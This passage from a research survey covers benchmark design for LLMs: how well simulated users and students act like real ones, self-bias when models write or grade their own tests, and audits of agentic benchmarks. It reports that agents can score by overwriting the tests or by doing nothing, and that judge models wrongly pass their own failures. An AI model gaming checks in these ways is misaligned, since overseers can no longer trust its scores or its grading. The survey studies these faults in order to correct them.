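Naous and colleagues then tested whether simulators criticise at the same points as real users. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of simulated criticisms that match a real one with the share of real criticisms that the simulator reproduces. A simulator that criticised at every turn would score about 53 on their test set. With prompting alone, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 57, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 72, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79. Gemini's lead is uncertain because it also labelled the real turns and judged the simulated ones. Training on real users' messages raised the smaller Gemma model's score to 72.

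*TellOnce* (2026) compares simulated corrections of coding agents with those of five AI researchers at 790 points in their work. The simulator had an F1 score of 0.906 out of 1 for when to step in, but it did worse at identifying the exact preference behind a correction.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined what triggers a complaint. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model labelled both the real and the simulated messages. Pushback included doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said and insisting on the original position:

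| User | Pushback after a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The Claude models replied in only 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations. Sonnet and Opus came fairly close to real users in how strongly they reacted to being challenged, but overall they pushed back more than twice as often as real users did. A builder therefore has to check both how often simulated users push back and what changes that rate.

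When simulating users, GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if a judge model rated the assistant's position correct and 49% of the time if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, objected that the argument was wrong.

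The gap between Luna and real users depends partly on how pushback is defined. After 21% of challenges, Luna said that the assistant had misread the request, often with a phrase like "I meant". Huang did not count these replies as pushback, although about half of them seemed to be disguised insistence. Counting that half shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them removes it. With a different judge model, there was also almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. The finding that Luna's pushback depends on correctness is firmer, since it held under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

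If a simulated user objects mostly when the assistant is wrong, a model that gives in to every objection will score higher than it should. FB-Bench reduces this bias by instructing GPT-4o to write misleading feedback about good answers. But a model that knows the right answer may write a weak false complaint, or correct the mistake it is supposed to make. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies made it push back less often but did not make it react more to being challenged. It helped to instruct Luna to use only what the user had shown, mainly because Luna then corrected the character it was playing less often.

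The data from real people also has limitations. Huang's main figures include only users who replied, and people left slightly more often after a challenge. In a sample of 300 conversations, with silence counted as no pushback, the rates were 14.0% and 6.7% for real users and 23.8% and 33.3% for Luna, so the gap was larger. Logs also don't record why someone left. The paid participants on tau-bench had a reason to finish each conversation but no real booking to lose, and all of them lived in the United States. Real customers might be angrier or give up sooner.

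### Simulated students who already know the answer

Knowledge that the simulated user shouldn't have causes similar trouble in tests of AI tutors. A good tutor finds out why a student made a mistake, so a simulated student should respond better to an accurate diagnosis than to a wrong one. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models the role of a student with a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, then gave them one of three kinds of feedback:

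- *Targeted* feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer.
- *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics.
- *Generic* feedback only tells the student that the answer is wrong.

For each kind, they measured how often the student switched to the correct answer. Their Selective Flip Score is the rate for targeted feedback minus the average of the other two, so a student who responds only to the right diagnosis would score close to 1. On one of the two sets of problems, the results included:

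| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective Flip Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The models solved the problem again from scratch as soon as they were told that the answer was wrong. Models that were better at solving problems were therefore less selective about which corrections they accepted when simulating students. Asking a model to explain the wrong answer first did not help. Several models explained the misconception convincingly but abandoned the misconception after any correction.

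A test with such a student barely separates good tutors from bad ones. Suppose tutor A diagnoses the misconception correctly 90% of the time and tutor B 50%. GPT-OSS-120B, as the student, switches 96% of the time after a right diagnosis and 94% after a wrong one, so the expected success rates are 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 95.8% for A and 95.0% for B. If the student instead switched 90% of the time after a right diagnosis and 20% after a wrong one, the rates would be 83% and 55%. Tutor A scores higher with both students, but the gap is only 0.8 points with the simulator, compared with 28 points with the other student.

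The study did not test real students, some of whom would also find the right answer after hearing only that theirs was wrong, so nobody knows how far below real students these models score. Do and colleagues also gave the models only a wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, which makes the answer easier to abandon. Training Qwen3-4B on examples of selective behaviour raised its score by 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.25 on the other.

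### What feedback tells a model that it cannot find alone

A complaint that a generator model writes from its own analysis of an answer can include only faults the model can find, but real users may notice others. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much feedback adds by having models revise faulty answers with and without it.

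They first planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers, with feedback at three levels of detail. They repaired the planted error in these shares of cases:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% | 37.1 |
| States only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30.2 |
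| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% | 26.9 |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% | 14.8 |

A repeat of the test used 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public conversations. Gemini addressed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and 89% after seeing it, while Qwen did so in 26% and 53%. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors, because the model that checked the repairs agreed well with a human annotator on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (kappa 0.24). A revision written after seeing the complaint also has an advantage when the test is whether it addresses that complaint.

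Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without showing it the feedback. They used only cases where the revision made with feedback had solved the problem and the other had not. Ties counted as mistakes. On real complaints, the judge chose the successful revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. With planted errors, it chose correctly in 55% and 81%, respectively. It had the most trouble with problems that a strong model could not solve unaided, and it tended to reward improvements in style.

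This helps explain an earlier, more pessimistic result from Liu and colleagues, who had a strong model answer requests again, either from scratch or with the user's feedback. An automatic scorer preferred the answer written with feedback in 48% of cases when the scorer saw the feedback, but in only 19% when it didn't. A judge in a feedback benchmark should therefore see the user's complaint, and the checklist should cover what the complaint asks for. Otherwise the judge may prefer a polished answer that ignores the user.

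### Assistants trained on simulated users

Another way to test a simulator's realism is to train an assistant with it, because an assistant that has practised with a realistic user should do better with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen assistant that differed only in the simulator they practised with. One simulator was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same larger model, further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Judge models rewarded the assistants for good conversations.

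Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better response each time. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

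Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with both simulators, using the judge models' scores from 0 to 100:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The role-playing simulator would have misled a benchmark builder in two ways. It showed a 20-point gain from role-play training that people did not notice, and it showed no real difference between two assistants that people could tell apart. The WildChat simulator did distinguish those two assistants, but it also showed a 12-point gain from role-play training. The judges may explain part of these gains, because the same models supplied the rewards during training and the assistants may have learned to produce responses that those models score highly.

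Training a simulator on real messages is not a general solution, however. On tau-bench, the four models trained to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the best ordinary models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. Such simulators seem better suited to open conversation, where the user does not have to keep track of many details. Suh and colleagues' experiment with people also covered only small assistants and writing tasks.

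### What this means for a single feedback turn

Many feedback benchmarks avoid some of the problems above by using only one simulated message, written in advance for a preset answer. Every candidate receives the same complaint, so the simulator cannot respond more favorably to one candidate than another, and the effects of its patience cannot accumulate over eight turns.

A single message can still be too helpful. For FB-Bench, GPT-4o replaced short, repetitive real feedback with more detailed messages. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the strong model and the weak one was 30 points with a bare statement that something was wrong, but 15 with a full explanation. Detailed feedback thus helps some models more than others. A benchmark builder could write each complaint at two or three levels of detail and report the scores for each level separately.

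The mix of complaints matters for the same reason. If one candidate is good at using hints and another at handling a plain "are you sure?", their ranking depends on how often each type occurs. A builder who has scores for each type can recalculate the total using frequencies from real logs. This only works if the benchmark's categories match those in the logs, and FB-Bench has no separate type for users who simply repeat their request.

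With a preset message, the test also ends too early to credit some good replies. If a tenant says only that a notice is wrong, the best response may be to ask which part, but that reply will probably fail the checklist because the notice has not changed. Crediting the question requires a second turn, and then the simulator's behaviour matters again.

Automatic checks can catch some faults in simulated messages. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a model checks each message against a list of common faults and rewrites it if necessary. Annotators who did not know which version was which preferred the rewritten message in 63.3% of 120 pairs. Both messages in each pair were simulated, so the result is not evidence that the rewritten ones were closer to what real users write. For false complaints, a builder should also check that the complaint is still false after the rewrite and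 that a real user could plausibly believe it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. With a single feedback turn, this takes fairly little work, because people only have to read an answer and write one message. A builder could collect real complaints about 100 of the preset answers, run every candidate on both the real and the simulated complaints, and compare the rankings. The builder would need to revise the checklists wherever people complained about something the generator had missed.

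## Experiments on models that write or grade their own tests

In FB-Bench, GPT models draft the items, grade the replies and are among the candidates being ranked. Such overlaps are common because builders tend to pick the strongest available model for every job. An overlap can give a candidate an unearned advantage, called self-bias, which can change the ranking because it differs between candidates. Researchers have measured self-bias by changing the writer or grader of a test while keeping the candidates the same.

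### Models that write the test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and each model then took all the tests. Raw scores would be misleading, since a model that writes easy questions raises everyone's score. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test, and define self-bias as

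self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias, the difference between them, is 0.10.

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These values are fractions of the reference average, so if that average were 60%, the bias in mathematics would be about 6 percentage points.

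The human-written tests were public, and a statistical check suggested that some of the models had been trained on them. A model trained on a human-written test does unusually well on it, which makes its self-bias look too small. This doesn't affect averages over the seven generators, because they were also the reference models, so their relative scores average 1 on any test.

To find the sources of the bias, the researchers let each model supply only one part of a test:

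| Source of bias | What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topic | Questions, which o3-mini rewords and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels make up 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The sum is larger than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so the parts probably overlap. The topic figures are less certain than the others because OpenAI's o3-mini was used instead of human annotators and two of the seven generators were also OpenAI models.

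Wrong labels help their author because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Take the puzzle about the monkey and the tree, where the right answer is 18 minutes and a tempting wrong one is 20. Suppose two models answer it with these probabilities:

| | Answers 18 | Answers 20 | Score with A's labels | Score with B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 70% | 58% | 38% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 38% | 68% |

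Model A matches its own label if it answers 18 both times (0.3² = 0.09) or 20 both times (0.7² = 0.49), for a total probability of 58%. It matches B's label with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. Each model scores higher than the other on the labels it wrote, although B is right far more often.

Yuan and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any set of T models. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y, then

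average score on own labels − average score on all models' labels = (1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares can't be negative. In the example the difference is 0.630 − 0.505 = 0.125. The proof covers only the average, and a model whose answers vary can score higher on the labels of a more consistent model than on its own. A model that answers 18 in 60% of cases and gives one other answer in the rest scores 52% on its own labels, but 60% on those of a model that always answers 18. The formula also implies that labels from a closely related model are hardly safer than a candidate's own, because two models with nearly the same answer probabilities match each other's labels about as often as their own.

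*SILENCER* has a remedy for each source of bias. The generators pool their lists of topics, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question, and the original generator reconsiders its label after it has seen the other models' answers and reasoning. The final test then mixes items from several generators. A generator contributes more items if its own test gives results similar to those of the mixed test. The table shows the effect on self-bias and on the correlation with human-written tests:

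| Version of the test | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Pooled topics, rewording and label checks | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| The same, with mixed generators | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| The same, with weighted generators | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

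Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and lowered self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It uses about 30% more tokens.

Mixing generators reduces self-bias the most, and much of the effect is dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the items has an advantage on only that seventh. With simple mixing, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven, while making the test four times as long did not change it. Candidates that wrote none of the items are still at a small disadvantage, so it's better if no generator is a candidate.

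By o3-mini's count, the label checks raised the share of correct labels modestly, from 87.7% to 89.2%, leaving about one label in nine wrong. The weighting can backfire if most generators share a mistake, because a generator that avoids it will disagree with the mixed test and contribute fewer items.

Every question in these tests has one correct answer. In a feedback benchmark, the closest equivalent of a wrong label is a checklist that requires something only its author would think to include. Yuan and colleagues did not test such checklists.

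### Models that write and grade the test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where answers are open-ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, using the prompts from Zero-Shot Benchmarking. All three models translated every text into English. The model that had written a text then graded the translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best:

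| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Only one of them can be the best translator, so at least two of the tests put the wrong model first.

Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55, and a negative number means that the model favours itself. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, they replaced the model's grades with those of MetricX-QE, an independent program that scores translations:

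| Model | Writes the texts only | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Writing the texts accounts for about half of Gemini's self-bias, four-fifths of GPT-4.1's and a sixth of Claude's. A remedy that works for one model may therefore do little for another. Grading alone, measured on human-written texts, gave results from −0.30 to −0.44, but those figures can't be combined with the others because the texts were different.

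In languages they handle poorly, the models wrote repetitive texts with recognisable patterns. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's repeated short sequences of words at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats a single word dozens of times, yet Gemini's own translation of it ends sensibly with "carrying out various other activities". Overall, Gemini was only slightly better than the other models at repairing such texts in translation. Claude wrote no such texts, which is consistent with its small bias from writing but can't explain its large bias from grading.

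The models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation at the same time. On Gemini's texts in Bemba, the translation error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A generator that must write a reference response for a feedback benchmark might likewise avoid requests that it can't handle. Even without the references, though, all three models still favoured themselves.

Using more varied texts can reduce the advantage a model gets from writing a test, but it leaves most of the advantage from grading it. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 least similar to its other texts and the 50 most similar. With the independent grader, all three models had less self-bias on the least similar texts, and Claude's disappeared. When the models graded their own tests, self-bias shrank from −0.40 to −0.25 for Gemini and from −0.69 to −0.60 for Claude, but hardly changed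 for GPT-4.1.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with chat prompts. They describe self-bias as near zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and Aymara, but this isn't true of GPT-4.1:

| Model | English | Korean | Bemba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Favouritism explains only part of GPT-4.1's figure. All three models had better average ranks on its English test than on the other two tests, probably because it gave more tied grades and tied answers share the better rank. The other two models gained about 0.11 each, so GPT-4.1's real advantage over them was closer to 0.09. The same calculation gives an advantage of about 0.14 in both Korean and Bemba. Builders therefore can't assume that a benchmark is free of self-bias just because the generator knows the language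 well.

Rankings of clearly weaker models were more reliable. In Bemba, all three tests put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen 3 third. The gaps between these models were large, and none of the three had written or graded the tests. So a single strong model may be good enough to rank a group of smaller models from other families.

### Judges that grade their relatives

A judge can also favour models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model, called "students", on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers to questions from two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

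On AlpacaEval, the students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates against each other when the small model was Mistral-7B:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The preference leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges:

- GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8)/2 = 45.95, and 55.1 is 19.9% above that.
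- Gemini's student averages (63.2 + 44.9)/2 = 54.05, and 63.2 is 16.9% above that.

The score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%. It measures disagreement between the two judges, so it can't show whether GPT-4o, Gemini or both are biased. When people judged 100 of the questions, Gemini appeared to favour its students most and Llama least.

The scores for all pairs were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval |
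|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The highest score here is 37.1%, but additional tests with a smaller Qwen student and with Chinese questions gave scores just above 50%. The scores depend on details such as the judge's instructions, and rewording these raised one score from 28.7% to 38.7%. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama mean that each judge treated its own student much as the other judge did. Either judge could still be biased, because both could prefer the same style.

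The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% when the teachers were the judges, 8.9% with the closely related models GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which the effect vanished. It was only 5.2% when students were trained on the teachers' choices between two answers instead of the teachers' own answers.

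A builder can't detect such relationships by asking the judge, because the large models recognised their students' answers at only about chance level. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82% of the time, so the text evidently contains identifying traces. These seem to be largely style and format, since the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style.

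Paraphrasing did not help in a second test, which used human verdicts to measure how much GPT-4's mistakes as a judge favoured models trained on GPT outputs. This bias was 17.8 points with no remedy and 18.7 with paraphrasing. The best remedy, correcting the judge's scores with similar examples that people had already labelled, reduced it to 7.3. The two tests used different models and measures, so they don't settle whether paraphrasing works.

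### Self-preference on checklist items

Yes/no questions might be expected to leave less room for favouritism than comparing whole answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that served as both candidates and judges. They used two benchmarks where a program can check every item: IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which tests computer code. Their main measure starts from items that an answer objectively fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the average rate for unrelated models. Some results for LiveCodeBench were:

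| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Six of the 12 judges were over 50% more likely to pass their own failures. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 were more likely to do so, but none by as much as 50%, and only two of the increases were clearly larger than chance would explain. GPT-5 was 47% more likely on IFEval, but that figure is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32 failures.

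A large ratio can have a small effect on scores. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 code tests, so wrongly passing 128 of those failures raised its own score by 2.3 points. It also wrongly passed about 52 of Claude Sonnet's failures, which raised Claude's score by 0.9 points. The bias moved the gap between the two models by about 1.3 points, which could change their ranking only if their scores were close. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high agreement rate would not have revealed the bias.

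Pombal and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's failures are harder to spot than other models' because strong models make subtle mistakes. They looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet's (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8). Subtle mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although one program's mistake can be harder to spot than another's even when both fail the same test.

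No program can check HealthBench answers, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models and subtracted the judge's general leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. The other ten judges were off by less than 3 points, and five of them underrated their own answers. The often-quoted shift of up to 10 points comes from one small, weak judge. However, the five-model vote included a model from every judge's family, which probably hides some bias. Without the GPT family in the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and that of GPT-OSS-120B from 1.00 to 1.26.

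Self-preference was stronger on criteria with negative points and in conversations about emergency referrals or communication. On IFEval, judges showed about as much self-preference when rating a single answer as when using a checklist, but much more when comparing two answers directly. More reasoning by the judge didn't reduce self-preference.

A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias on LiveCodeBench, where its majority vote lowered the ratio for GPT-5's failures from 20.2 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Panels can't remove the bias completely, because their members share some errors. A majority needs three votes, so whenever the panel wrongly passed a GPT-5 program, at least two judges from other families had accepted it too. Some of GPT-5's mistakes are evidently hard for any judge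 to find.

### How much self-preference reflects real quality

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) both warn that comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other answers confuses bias with quality. An independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, can separate the two.

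Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this is not enough. A judge that can't tell two answers apart and guesses will vote for its own answer in half of the cases where that answer is worse, which can look like strong favouritism. They therefore replace the judge's own answer with another model's answer that is also worse than its rival, and count as self-preference only the extra votes that the judge's own answer gets over this replacement.

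On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, no more than its uncertainty would explain. Llama-3.1-8B did so 39.1% of the time, 6.8 points more than uncertainty would explain. Over 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. But the unexplained self-preference on AlpacaEval grew with the size of the Qwen model, from 4.9 points with 7 billion parameters to 11.9 with 32 billion. Benchmark builders mostly use much larger judges, so uncertainty may explain less of their judges' self-preference than the average suggests.

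Newer studies disagree on whether LLM judges favor their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of itself and of others, but nearly every other judge also rated it highly. SimulatorArena's model raters also showed no self-bias. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers 0.3 to 2.9 places higher than other judges did. The two GPT judges had the largest bias, although their answers ranked only second and fourth overall, so quality does not explain the pattern.

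The choice of measure may account for some of the disagreement. In the medical study, one GPT judge placed its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, yet had the most negative self-bias of all judges when bias was measured in points. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer a low score but scores the other answers even lower. For a benchmark that ranks models, comparing ranks is more relevant.

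A judge can also distort a ranking without preferring its own answers at all. Suppose the judge model and another candidate each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge passes all correct answers. The judge model fails 20 questions that it doesn't understand. On these it passes half of the wrong answers, whoever wrote them. The other candidate fails 10 of the same questions and 10 that the judge model can solve, where the judge passes only a tenth of the wrong answers. Their scores are:

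- Judge model: 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90
- Other candidate: 80 + 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 86

Roytburg and colleagues' method would find no self-preference here, because the judge treats both models' wrong answers to the same question alike. The judge model still gains 4 points, because all of its mistakes are on the questions where the judge is weakest. Paraphrasing the answers would not correct this, but a reliable reference response would. Judges from other model families would also correct it, provided they fail on different questions.

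## Audits of released benchmarks and evidence from their use

Outsiders inspecting the items in public benchmarks and developers training models on them have each found faults that the builders missed.

### What benchmark papers report

For their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. One expert then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper:

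| What the paper includes | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The "evidence" category is broad and includes papers whose authors only argue that their design captures what users want. The percentages are also approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers had an average kappa of only 0.52.

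The review also found that 47.5% of benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size, compared with the 31.2% that have LLM-generated items. Bean and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the larger figure may include items made by templates or simple programs. The results in the table cover all benchmarks together, so they can't show whether builders of synthetic benchmarks report more or less than others.

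### Passing a test by doing nothing

A benchmark may not work even if its paper reports everything on this list. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had tasks that could be impossible or have a shortcut, seven had scoring that could misjudge the result, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

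One of the ten was tau-bench, the customer-service test on which Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with people. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

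Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of the score errors in several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software) | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to +100 |
| tau-bench, airline | Doing nothing counts as success | Up to +38 |
| KernelBench (graphics-chip code) | The tests miss important cases | About +31 |
| WebArena (websites) | The scoring accepts padded or empty answers | +1.4 to +5.2 |
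| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since release | −28 |

The figures for SWE-Lancer and tau-bench are what an agent with no relevant ability could score. Published scores were not necessarily inflated by that much, because a capable agent may refuse a forbidden request for the right reason.

Later versions of tau-bench still have this problem. *Veritas* (2026) tested 146 airline and banking tasks from the second version, τ²-bench, and found some on which the official check could not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

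Feedback benchmarks need the same kind of test. On FB-Bench, for example, a program that repeats the earlier answer could outscore some of the models. Builders can easily run three such programs: one that repeats the earlier answer, one that agrees with every complaint, and one that returns a blank.

### How many tau-bench tasks are faulty

Estimates of how many of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks are flawed range from 7 to 31, mainly because auditors count different kinds of flaws. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand and found that 31 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions lacked a necessary detail. For example, a simulated user is told to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. A Princeton University page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 airline tasks with known faults in grading or specification.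 In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) counted only failures caused by a written policy that allows more than one defensible action, and found seven affected tasks.

In one disputed task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", and the answer key requires a certificate for $150. Cuadron and colleagues call the key wrong because the booking did not change. Cao considers both readings defensible, since "after" may describe the usual order of events and not a condition. Three models failed the task in all 12 runs. In one run, GPT-5 changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150, but it failed because the flights are unchanged in the answer key.

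Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys and added missing details to the instructions. The average scores over three runs changed as follows:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

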